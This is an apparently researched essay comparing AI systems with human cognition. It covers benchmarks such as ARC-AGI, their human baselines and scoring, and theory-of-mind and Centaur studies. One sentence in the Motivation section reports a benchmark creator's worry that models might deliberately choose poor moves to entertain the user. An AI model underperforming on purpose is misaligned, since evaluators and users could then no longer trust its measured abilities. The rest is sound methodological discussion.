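All six profiles had much the same shape, which fits the evidence that models differ mainly in overall level. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out in planning, with a level of 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next-best system. Several of the others were small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini, so these averages are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

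The estimated levels vary far more than the accuracy figures. Accuracy was 59% on questions that demanded semantic memory and 57% on those that demanded planning, yet the estimated levels were 5.6 and 2.0. Nearly every question demanded both, so the statistical model had to infer which one caused each failure. The three weakest capabilities were the hardest to separate from others. The level for semantic memory is also an extrapolation, because it exceeds the demand of any question in the battery.

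Prunty and colleagues also surveyed 410 employees in six occupational domains, including warehouse work, programming and hospitality. The employees picked the five most important activities in their jobs and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most. Planning, language and several kinds of memory received the most points. Few employees chose object permanence, the systems' weakest capability. The researchers suggest that people may not notice how much they rely on it, because it is automatic.

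The employees rated their work but did not take the tests, so the study doesn't show how the six systems compare with people. Prunty and colleagues propose giving people some of the same questions, which would put people and systems on one scale.

#### Can a language model rate the questions?

It may be circular to use a language model to decide what a question demands and then use that question to test language models. Prunty and colleagues reply that the two roles are separate. The rating model only sorts questions by rules that human experts wrote, and earlier research has found that language models can agree well with human raters.

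This addresses the objection that the models set their own standards, but they may still have applied those standards badly. Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems tested. The other rater, GPT-4o, might make the same mistakes, and then their agreement would be little evidence that the ratings are right. On every capability that the researchers kept, the two raters were within one level of each other at least 74% of the time. That much agreement is not hard to reach when most demands fall at level 1 or 2. Having human experts rate a sample of the questions without seeing the models' ratings would be a better check on this battery.

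A larger problem, which even perfect ratings wouldn't solve, is that the scales describe what a question demands of a person. Human programmers rely on planning and memory for procedures, but an AI might write the same program by matching statistical patterns. Prunty and colleagues concede that they can't settle this within their framework and would need to compare its predictions with how systems perform in real jobs. ADeLe lets testers measure a system in terms of human abilities, but it doesn't test its assumption that those terms suit AI systems.

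### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure traits such as intelligence in AI and should develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

They argue that test designers choose and calibrate their questions on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and an AI doesn't belong to it. They also argue that the trait a test measures may not carry over to AI, because psychologists arrived at it by studying creatures with bodies and social lives. In either case, an AI's score may not predict what the same score would predict for a person.

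In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behavior on realistic tasks. The scores did not predict the behavior and were sometimes negatively correlated with it.

Benchmarks written for AI can have similar problems. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average score by training it on law, but it would be absurd to say this had increased the model's general intelligence. They also warn against validating a new intelligence test by showing that it correlates with older ones, since all of them might measure the amount of computing power used in training.

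Defenders of human tests can reply that the most direct evidence against the tests comes from questionnaires about personality and attitudes, which ask models to describe themselves or give opinions. Many of these questions have no right answer, whereas a model that solves a new logic puzzle has shown that it can solve it, however it works internally. This reply is strong if the claim is only that the system can solve puzzles of that kind. It is weaker if a tester awards points for "reasoning" in general, because that assumes success on the puzzle predicts success on other problems in machines as it does in people. The puzzle also has to be new, and Prunty and colleagues note that models have probably met many human psychological tests, or close copies, in training.

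Tests built only around how AI systems differ from one another also couldn't show whether a system matches people. Someone who defines AGI by human cognitive functions needs tasks that people can do and a record of how well people do them. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can help show what models can do, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of a human trait without evidence that the test works the same way for models and people.

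They also discuss Moritz Hardt's defense of benchmarks, that benchmarks rank models reliably even when exact scores change between versions of a test. They agree, but reply that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A ranking that puts a model above a group of people on one task may therefore not hold for another.

A cautious tester can keep using human tasks, reword them as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, and draw weaker conclusions from the results. AI researchers can also run experiments that psychologists can't. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change a model's training, start every test afresh and ask as many questions as they like. For example, they could train a model on one kind of spatial puzzle and see whether it improves at other kinds. If it improved only at the kind it had practiced, they would have little reason to give it a single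 score for spatial ability.

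## Comparing machines with samples of people

To find out whether a system matches people, researchers have to give both the same tasks. The result depends on whom they recruit, what they count as a pass and how they run the sessions. Google DeepMind has published a plan for making this comparison across a list of cognitive functions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has tested hundreds of people on unfamiliar problems.

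### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose three stages. In the first, testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks covering each of the ten faculties. The tasks should be unpublished, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, such as multiple-choice and open questions, because the format itself can raise or lower a score.

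In the second stage, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a wide range of people, but they limit it to educated adults because they also want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain through schooling and fully develop only as adults. They don't specify a country, although this affects how demanding the comparison is, because people who finish secondary school are a more select group in countries where few do.

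In the third stage, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, which requires one score per faculty for every person and every system. They could simply combine the task results, or use a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each question, as Prunty and colleagues did.

Estimating a percentile near the top requires a large sample of people. If a system outperforms 99 people out of 100, the estimate depends on the one person who did better, and the system's true position in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about the 95th percentile to nearly the 100th. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, which adds uncertainty, so testers have to repeat the tasks as well.

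Burnell and colleagues described three hypothetical profiles. A system below the median on at least one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further checks because no sample captures everything people can do. They did not publish a profile of a real system, and they considered existing tests inadequate for making one.

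### Tests from the 2026 hackathon

Google DeepMind ran its contest for tests of the five least-covered faculties on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from March 17 to April 16, 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, including four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple games that change partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of the benchmark's creators, explains the design. In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes during the game, so the player may need a new strategy. In one game, the AI model Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, but kept building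 because it had already started.

The battle games resemble a Pokémon fight between two teams of three creatures. The player has to discover which creatures do well against which, and in one version these strengths reverse partway through. Another model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal matchup on its third turn but went on testing worse ones until about turn 13. It then stopped exploring when the strengths reversed, although it needed to explore again to find the new best matchups.

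In both examples, the model failed to act on information it already had. A test of only whether the model noticed the change would miss this failure. But Turn Bench can't yet give a model's percentile among people, because only five people tried it. They found the battle games trivial, which suggests that many adults would do well. The creator also acknowledges having no evidence that a good score predicts good performance at real work.

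The same article suggests testing metacognition with bets instead of asking a model how confident it is. If a player gains one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining, they earn the most points on average by answering only when more than 75% sure. Testers could work out how confident the player is by varying the stakes. People could take the same bets, but someone who dislikes risk would decline too often and appear less confident than they are.

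One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The title refers to a different winning entry, which online commenters accused of being AI-generated. The article gives no evidence for the accusation.

### Which people to compare with

DeepMind's proposed sample sets the standard at the level of fairly ordinary adults. This works well for functions that everyone uses, such as attention, but less well for specialist skills. For example, nearly all of a sample of American adults would score zero if asked to translate a contract from Finnish. A system that knew a little Finnish would outperform almost all of them with a useless translation.

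Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework, from 2023, uses skilled adults instead. For the contract, the system would be compared with people who know both languages, and it would fail. This seems a better standard for judging whether AI can do a job. It is harder to apply to a function such as short-term memory, because there is no obvious group of people skilled at it.

Testers could also require a system to match the best person at each task. Burnell and colleagues mention a version in which the system must reach the highest score in the sample on every faculty, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to measure. The maximum also rises with the size of the sample, so testing more people could make the same system look worse. On a normally distributed test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people would score about 138 on average,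 and the best of 10,000 about 158.

The most demanding standard requires a system to succeed at every task that at least one person can do. *H-ARC* (2024) gave the original ARC-AGI puzzles to people online, with about ten people trying each puzzle. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of those people found the solution. The researchers took this as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any of them.

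That is a reasonable conclusion about what humans can do, but it is weak evidence of what any one person can do. If each of ten people had a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of the others, at least one of them would solve it 99.99% of the time. A system that solved 90% of the puzzles would do far better than any member of the group but worse than the group combined.

### How many people would qualify?

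Being above the median on all ten faculties may sound like an ordinary level of ability, but few people would manage it. If the faculties were independent, a person would have a 1 in 2 chance of being above the median on each, and the chance of being above it on all ten would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Human abilities correlate, however, so the real share is higher. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, which is close to the average that Ilić and Gignac give for human tests. A person's score on faculty i is then proportional to

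G + Eᵢ

Here G is a component that all ten faculties share, and Eᵢ is specific to faculty i. All eleven components are independent and have the same normal distribution, with an average of 0. The person is above the median on faculty i if G + Eᵢ is positive, which means that G is greater than −Eᵢ. The person is above the median on all ten faculties only if G is greater than all of the values −E₁ to −E₁₀.

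Because the distribution is symmetric, changing the sign of each Eᵢ does not change the probabilities. The answer is therefore the probability that G is the largest of eleven numbers from the same distribution. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so that probability is 1 in 11.

A common objection to demanding definitions of AGI is that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that most people fail can't be a definition of general intelligence. Critics aim this mainly at definitions that require an AI to do anything that any human can do, since nobody has world-class ability in every field. But in the calculation, even with fairly strong correlations, about 91% of people would fail to beat the median on at least one of the ten faculties, so the objection also applies to the much lower bar of beating the median on all ten.

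The objection is right that such a system would not be a typical person. But a person can fall below the median on a function without lacking it, as someone who plans slightly worse than average can still plan. A tester who wanted "human-level" to describe an ordinary adult could therefore set the bar at a lower percentile. On the same assumptions, half of all people would pass if the bar for each faculty were at about the 14th percentile.

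There are still reasons to hold machines to a higher standard. People can make up for their weaknesses by working together, as when someone who is bad with numbers hires an accountant. Copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so they can't compensate for each other. Much of what people hope or fear from AGI, such as rapid scientific progress, also depends on abilities that few people have. These are good reasons to track higher levels of performance, but those levels aren't typical of humans. If testers publish percentiles, readers can choose the threshold that suits their purpose.

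Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on every faculty can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but a different half may fall below the system each time. By the same calculation, a system exactly at the median on all ten faculties would outperform only 1 person in 11 on every one of them. Their description of the 99th-percentile system is more accurate. About 93% of people would score below that system on every faculty, though only about 1 person in 100,000 would equal it on all ten.

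### People on ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to one or more new grids. For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room after a short tutorial on the controls. Each person received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

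The participants made 13,405 attempts at individual grids, of which 8,277 (62%) succeeded. A successful attempt typically took 2.2 minutes. The researchers counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds, so some failures may come from people skipping puzzles that looked hard. Participants' occupations, programming skills and ratings of their own puzzle-solving ability had no clear relationship with their results, so it would be hard to identify "skilled adults" for this test in advance.

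Many of the puzzles in these sessions did not reach the final test. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had each solved one or more of its grids within two tries. Two to ten people tried each puzzle in the final test. On average, 75% of the attempts at a puzzle succeeded, and 66% of all attempts at individual grids did.

When the researchers say that people can solve 100% of the puzzles, they mean that at least two people solved each one. The figure is 100% because they discarded every puzzle that fewer than two people solved. This rule can keep puzzles that most people would fail. If only 30% of people could solve a puzzle and ten people tried it, there would be an 85% chance that at least two would succeed.

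AI systems scored below 5% when the test came out in 2025, but have since passed the average human result. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the unpublished puzzles in the 2026 competition, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms Chen's score.

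Chen's system scored much higher than the average participant's attempt, but below the 100% that people achieved together. The published human figures don't show what percentage of participants would have scored above 91%, because they pool the attempts of hundreds of people who saw different puzzles.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, has a more complicated human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests in which 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games at a center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game the foundation eventually used. The foundation considered a game only if at least two of them had completed every level on their first encounter.

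The AI score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as whether it finishes. An action is a move that affects the game, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used. The human baseline is the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. If four of ten people finish, in 20, 25, 30 and 60 actions, the baseline is 30. The six who failed don't affect it, so the baseline describes a typical successful player.

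If the human baseline for a level is h and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

A system that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. To penalize systems that try moves blindly until something works, the foundation squares the ratio of the baseline's action count to the system's. A system that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score slightly above 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

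Later levels count for more because they depend on what a player has learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 100% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) / 15 = 47%

The system has completed four of the five levels but scores less than 50%. People would lose points the same way. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that humans can complete them, not that every participant would score 100% on this scale. Many participants failed to finish games, and half of those who completed a level used at least as many actions as the baseline.

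Efficiency is worth measuring in a test of learning, because a system that needs thousands of moves to discover a simple rule has not learned it as well as a person who needs ten. But *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions against treating humanlike efficiency as the definition of good reasoning. A careful player might lose points for making a few extra moves to check a theory, while a lucky guesser would score well.

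#### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with the standard harness, but 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 96% figure must refer to the second harness, since a system that efficient would have scored far more than 62.7%.

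The difference comes from what the model can carry from one move to the next. The software sends the model a separate request for each move, and the model reasons privately before it replies. In the instructions it published at launch, the foundation tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. If the model privately works out what a red square does, it must therefore write that in its reply or work it out again.

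People kept their thoughts between moves, so the second harness is closer to the conditions they played under, and its 99.9% seems the fairer figure for a comparison with people. The standard harness is better for ranking models because it treats every company's models alike. The 99.9% measures efficiency against a typical successful player. It is not a percentile, so it doesn't mean that Astra outperformed 99.9% of people.

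The foundation has good reason to be wary of special harnesses. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games. Keeping a model's reasoning is different, because it gives the model no information about the games and would help with almost any long task.

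Newer models have narrowed the gap between the two conditions. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 81.2% with the standard harness. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with a harness that its developer's interface supports.

### What makes a comparison fair

Burnell and colleagues' rule of identical conditions helps, but identical conditions can still favor one side, for example when it has had more practice. The participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study had never seen the games, and each could try a game only once, but AI developers can train a model on millions of similar problems before the test.

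There is evidence that this happened with the earlier puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers without explaining that each number stood for a color. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the same colors that the ARC-AGI puzzles assign to those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as a strong sign that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. The foundation designed the unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones so that preparation would be harder.

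People also bring relevant practice to the tests, since most adults have spent years using screens and many have played video games. To reduce this advantage, ARC-AGI-3 avoids letters, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go". Its games still require an understanding of objects, basic geometry and simple physics, which people learn long before they are tested.

#### Tools

Taking tools away from people can make an AI look better than it would in practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of 304 difficult medical cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of them correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists who weren't allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the AI would want to compare it with doctors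 who could do both.

Testers can also handicap an AI by leaving out part of the system. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, Kang and Aaron (2026), who work on Kaggle's benchmarks, describe a dispute over a benchmark that Kaggle had published with one AI company. A rival company reported much better results for its own model after rerunning the test with compaction, a feature that condenses earlier parts of a long task so that the model can keep working. Kaggle had left compaction off for every model, so its comparison was consistent but underestimated what at least one company's customers could get from the product.

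Outside software can also raise a model's score at a high cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a verified harness that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. The harness raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. A tester interested only in ability could reasonably use the higher score, but someone asking whether the system can replace a person at the same cost would also need the cost per puzzle.

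#### Time

The time limit can reverse the result of a comparison between AI and people. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks on which human experts have also worked. Margondai and colleagues cite results from 2024 in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI. The AI systems in that comparison are now out of date, but researchers still have to choose a time limit.

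The right time limit depends on the purpose of the test. A two-hour limit suits someone who needs a quick result, while a 32-hour limit better shows whether a system can carry out a project. Testers could publish results for several limits, as RE-Bench did, and show where one side overtakes the other.

ARC-AGI-3 treats time differently for people and models. The organizers asked people to finish a game within about 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model's thinking time doesn't affect its score, so a model can spend a long time comparing possible moves before making one. A person who did the same might run out of time.

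The foundation instead limits a model to five times the human figure for actions on each level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed in that many actions would earn only 4%. But players have to complete the levels in order, so a model that needed slightly more actions would presumably also lose the chance to play the later levels, which carry more weight.

#### Motivation

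People who don't try hard will score below their ability. The $5 bonus in the ARC-AGI studies gave people a reason to try, but also a reason to skip hard puzzles and look for easy ones. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, a few participants rushed through the games this way, and the foundation excluded their sessions. Excluding them makes the baseline a better measure of what people can do when they try, but slightly less representative of how a random sample of people behaves.

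Models raise a similar problem, because rewording a prompt can change how well they perform. Turn Bench's creator worried that models might be choosing poor moves deliberately, perhaps to entertain the user, and recommended testing each model with a range of prompts. If testers remove careless people from the human sample but give the AI only one prompt, they are comparing people near their best with a machine that might have done better with a different prompt.

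## Whether equal performance shows the same function

An AI system might do as well as people on every test of a function and still reach its answers in a way that no person does. Whether it has replicated the function depends on whether replication requires the same results, the same pattern of successes and errors, or the same internal process.

### Marr's levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which researchers can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents the information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, a schoolchild and a computer can both subtract, so they match at the computational level. But their algorithms differ, because the child works in columns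 of decimal digits and the computer works in binary. Their implementations also differ, because the child uses neurons and the computer uses transistors.

A system that gets the same results as a person by a different process replicates the person's cognitive function only if replication means getting the same results. Errors can give evidence about the process when only the answers are visible. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will work out 52 − 38 as 26 instead of 14. Another child who makes the same mistakes probably uses the same faulty method. This evidence is weaker for a system trained to copy children's answers, because it might learn to give 26 without following that method.

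Burnell and colleagues cite Marr when they explain that their taxonomy concerns what a system accomplishes, not how. Hendrycks and colleagues also score results, but they want to know whether a system has the "underlying" abilities. They also want to rule out success through compensatory strategies, which is partly a question about process. ARC-AGI-3 counts a system's actions as well as its successes, but both are outward behavior. Theories of human cognition such as ACT-R have the more demanding aim of reproducing the steps of human thought.

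The aims of modelling human cognition and building an AGI can conflict. A good model of human arithmetic has to make the mistakes people make, while an AGI only has to do arithmetic at least as well as people do.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligent behavior doesn't prove intelligence. He imagined programmers writing every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and storing them in a machine. Whenever a tester types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the one so far and prints its next line. The machine would converse as well as its programmers, but Block considered it no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior.

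Nobody could build this machine. If a tester can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table must cover 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, because it is about what intelligence is. But for someone testing real systems, the size of the table is a good answer to the argument. If the tasks are new and unpublished, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, no one can have stored all the answers in advance.

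A system that hasn't stored a particular story might still use a learned shortcut that fits thousands of stories, such as "when someone leaves the room and an object moves, name the first location". A new story with the same plot wouldn't reveal the shortcut, but a change to the plot might.

### Altered theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test theory of mind. In the best-known task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children pass if they realize that Sally will look in the basket. In another task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside.

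Michal Kosinski tested language models on 40 false-belief tasks that an assistant wrote for the study, so the models couldn't have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But Tomer Ullman showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that GPT-3.5 passed original tasks but failed slightly altered versions. In one original task, a person reads the wrong label on a bag of popcorn and forms a false belief about what is inside. In an altered version, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief.

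Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out why models failed on it. They concluded that models often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. The models may therefore have been able to track beliefs but not to work out what the character initially believed. This failure is narrower than lacking a theory of mind but still serious, since people learn much of what they know by looking.

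Other alterations caused worse failures. Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied who entered, left, spoke and moved objects, and selected stories that were difficult for models. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) cite these figures but add that adults sometimes fail altered items too. A fair test of whether models are more brittle than people would also need stories selected to be difficult for people.

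De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new task for each of Ullman's types of alteration, because the original tasks might have been in the models' training data. Reasoning models, a newer type that developers train to work through a problem before answering, were consistently less affected by changes in wording and plot. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but have probably not acquired a new form of theory-of-mind reasoning. Their study supports the first claim better than the second, because they compared the models' behavior and not their internal workings.

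### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues studied the internal processing of language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to see how they solve false-belief tasks. That model has 1,920 attention heads, small components that move information from one part of a text to another. The researchers used pairs of stories, such as one in which Alice watches an object move and one in which she looks away. They copied a single head's output from one story into the model's processing of the other. If this shifted the model's answer in the predicted direction, the head evidently helped produce that answer.

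The researchers found two largely separate groups of attention heads. Heads in the middle layers registered whether Alice's belief differed from the facts, and heads in later layers retrieved the location needed for the answer. When the researchers removed the signal for a false belief, the later heads shifted most of their attention from the object's old location to its current one.

The model used similar heads for stories about outdated photographs and for computer code. In Python, one command makes an independent copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. Another only gives the list a second name, so any change appears under both names. Predicting what the code will print therefore depends on recognizing whether a list is an outdated copy. Across all the heads, the effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph stories and at 0.87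 with those in the code.

The researchers also transferred the signal from one kind of task to another. Adding the signal from the photograph stories changed the model's preference between two answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next words, compared with 20.9 for the signal from the belief stories themselves. Transfer in other directions was weaker. For example, the belief signal had 36% as much effect on code as the signal from code.

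These results are good evidence that the model doesn't simply repeat a memorized plot about Sally. They also suggest that it differs from people, who have a brain region, the right temporoparietal junction, that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The standard interpretation is that people have specialized processes for thinking about minds, though some researchers dispute this. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has processes that deal only with beliefs.

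If replication means getting the same results, a general mechanism is as good as a specialized one. But the finding raises doubt about whether the test measures theory of mind. De Haan and colleagues cite a rule that it should not be possible to pass a theory-of-mind task using an easier process. If a model can use much the same mechanism for the Sally story and a Python list, its success shows that it can keep track of outdated information. That success is weaker evidence that the model understands motives, jokes or lies.

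### Centaur, a model of human choices

Some researchers want a model that makes the same choices as people, including the bad ones. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They transcribed each person's session into text, and the resulting model, Centaur, learned to predict the person's next choice.

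Centaur is a version of Llama with extra training on the choices of 90% of the participants in a set of psychology experiments. It was tested on the other 10%. Each choice was scored as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%.

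Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. In the two-step task, players choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to the other. They then choose an alien, who may give them treasure. Centaur was trained on this version, and it still predicted people's choices well when the story involved magic carpets instead of spaceships. In another test, Centaur predicted choices among three options better than a specialized model did, although it had not been trained on any three-option version of the game.

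#### Predicting choices and behaving like a person

When Centaur predicts a choice, it is given everything the person did earlier, so one wrong prediction doesn't affect the next. A harder test is to have it play a whole game based on its own previous choices. In one game that Binz and colleagues tested this way, people averaged 52.8 points and Centaur averaged 54.1. In the two-step task, Centaur also reproduced the range of strategies found among people. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined three tasks and found that the behavior Centaur generated differed systematically from human data. Matching people's average score in one game evidently doesn't guarantee humanlike behavior in others.

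Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues looked for experiments in which Centaur would behave unlike a person. It recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven, and a prompt could make it give reaction times of one millisecond, as Cathleen O'Grady reported in the *Science* article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that even a model without these flaws might not explain anything, because a model can predict behavior without explaining it.

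In the digit test, recalling 256 digits counts as replicating the human function if the goal is to match or exceed human results, but not if the goal is to reproduce human limits.

#### Does Centaur use shortcuts?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understands the experiments or relies on patterns in the sequence of choices. They used four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four when Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. When they removed everything except the previous choices, it still beat those models on two of the four.

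The misleading instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Centaur is meant to predict a person rather than obey the prompt. If the transcript shows someone choosing other letters despite an order to choose J, a good model should predict that the person will keep ignoring the order. Centaur also made better predictions with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks did not refute the wider research program but were enough "to shift the burden of proof".

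Oh and Gobet (2026) have since tested the shortcut theory more broadly in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments. On their scale, 1 means a model keeps all its predictive accuracy and 0 means it does no better than chance. Removing the instructions left a score of 0.84. The score fell to −0.12 when the researchers also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points".

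The models therefore depended heavily on the content of the experiments, although the size of the fall may exaggerate how heavily. A model that only lacked information could stay at chance by giving every option the same probability. Scores below chance suggest that the unfamiliar wording also led the models to make confident mistakes.

Oh and Gobet found a clearer limit when they tested 14 specially trained models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. All 14 had beaten the best model without that training on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people's choices are in familiar experiments, and so how much a psychological theory could still improve. They deny that the models are theories of cognition.

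### The LAPITHS analysis

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to what they call the ascription fallacy. People commit this fallacy when they observe that an AI performs like humans, conclude that it works as humans do, and then explain its output with theories of the human mind. Their framework, LAPITHS, rates how closely a system's structure follows a theory of human cognition, how many domains the system covers, and how well its performance matches people's.

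They applied it to Centaur and the two-step task. Suppose a player finds treasure after a spaceship makes an unusual trip to the wrong planet. A simple learner repeats the choice of ship because it led to a reward. A learner who takes the ships' usual routes into account switches, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. People tend to mix these strategies. Da Pelo and colleagues chose four features of the human process and gave Centaur credit for one:

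| Feature of the human process | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Updating estimates after each reward | 1/3 | No, because its parameters stay fixed during the game |
| Combining the ships' usual routes with the value of each planet | 1/3 | No explicit mechanism |
| Keeping information in mind until the reward arrives | 1/6 | Yes |
| Having a small working memory | 1/6 | No |

Centaur scored 0.17 for structure, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counted for half the total and the other two for a quarter each, so its overall score for cognitive plausibility was 0.42. Varying the weights by 30% gave totals between 0.32 and 0.51.

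The gap between 0.96 and 0.17 illustrates the ascription fallacy well, but the score for structure is questionable. Da Pelo and colleagues based it on Centaur's design rather than tracing the model's internal processing, as Sahin and colleagues did with Qwen. A model with fixed parameters can still change its predictions as it reads about more rewards, and it might combine routes and values without a separate component for this. Da Pelo and colleagues would say that such a model performs the function without the human mechanism. Someone would have to trace Centaur's internal processing to settle whether the mechanism is present in another form.

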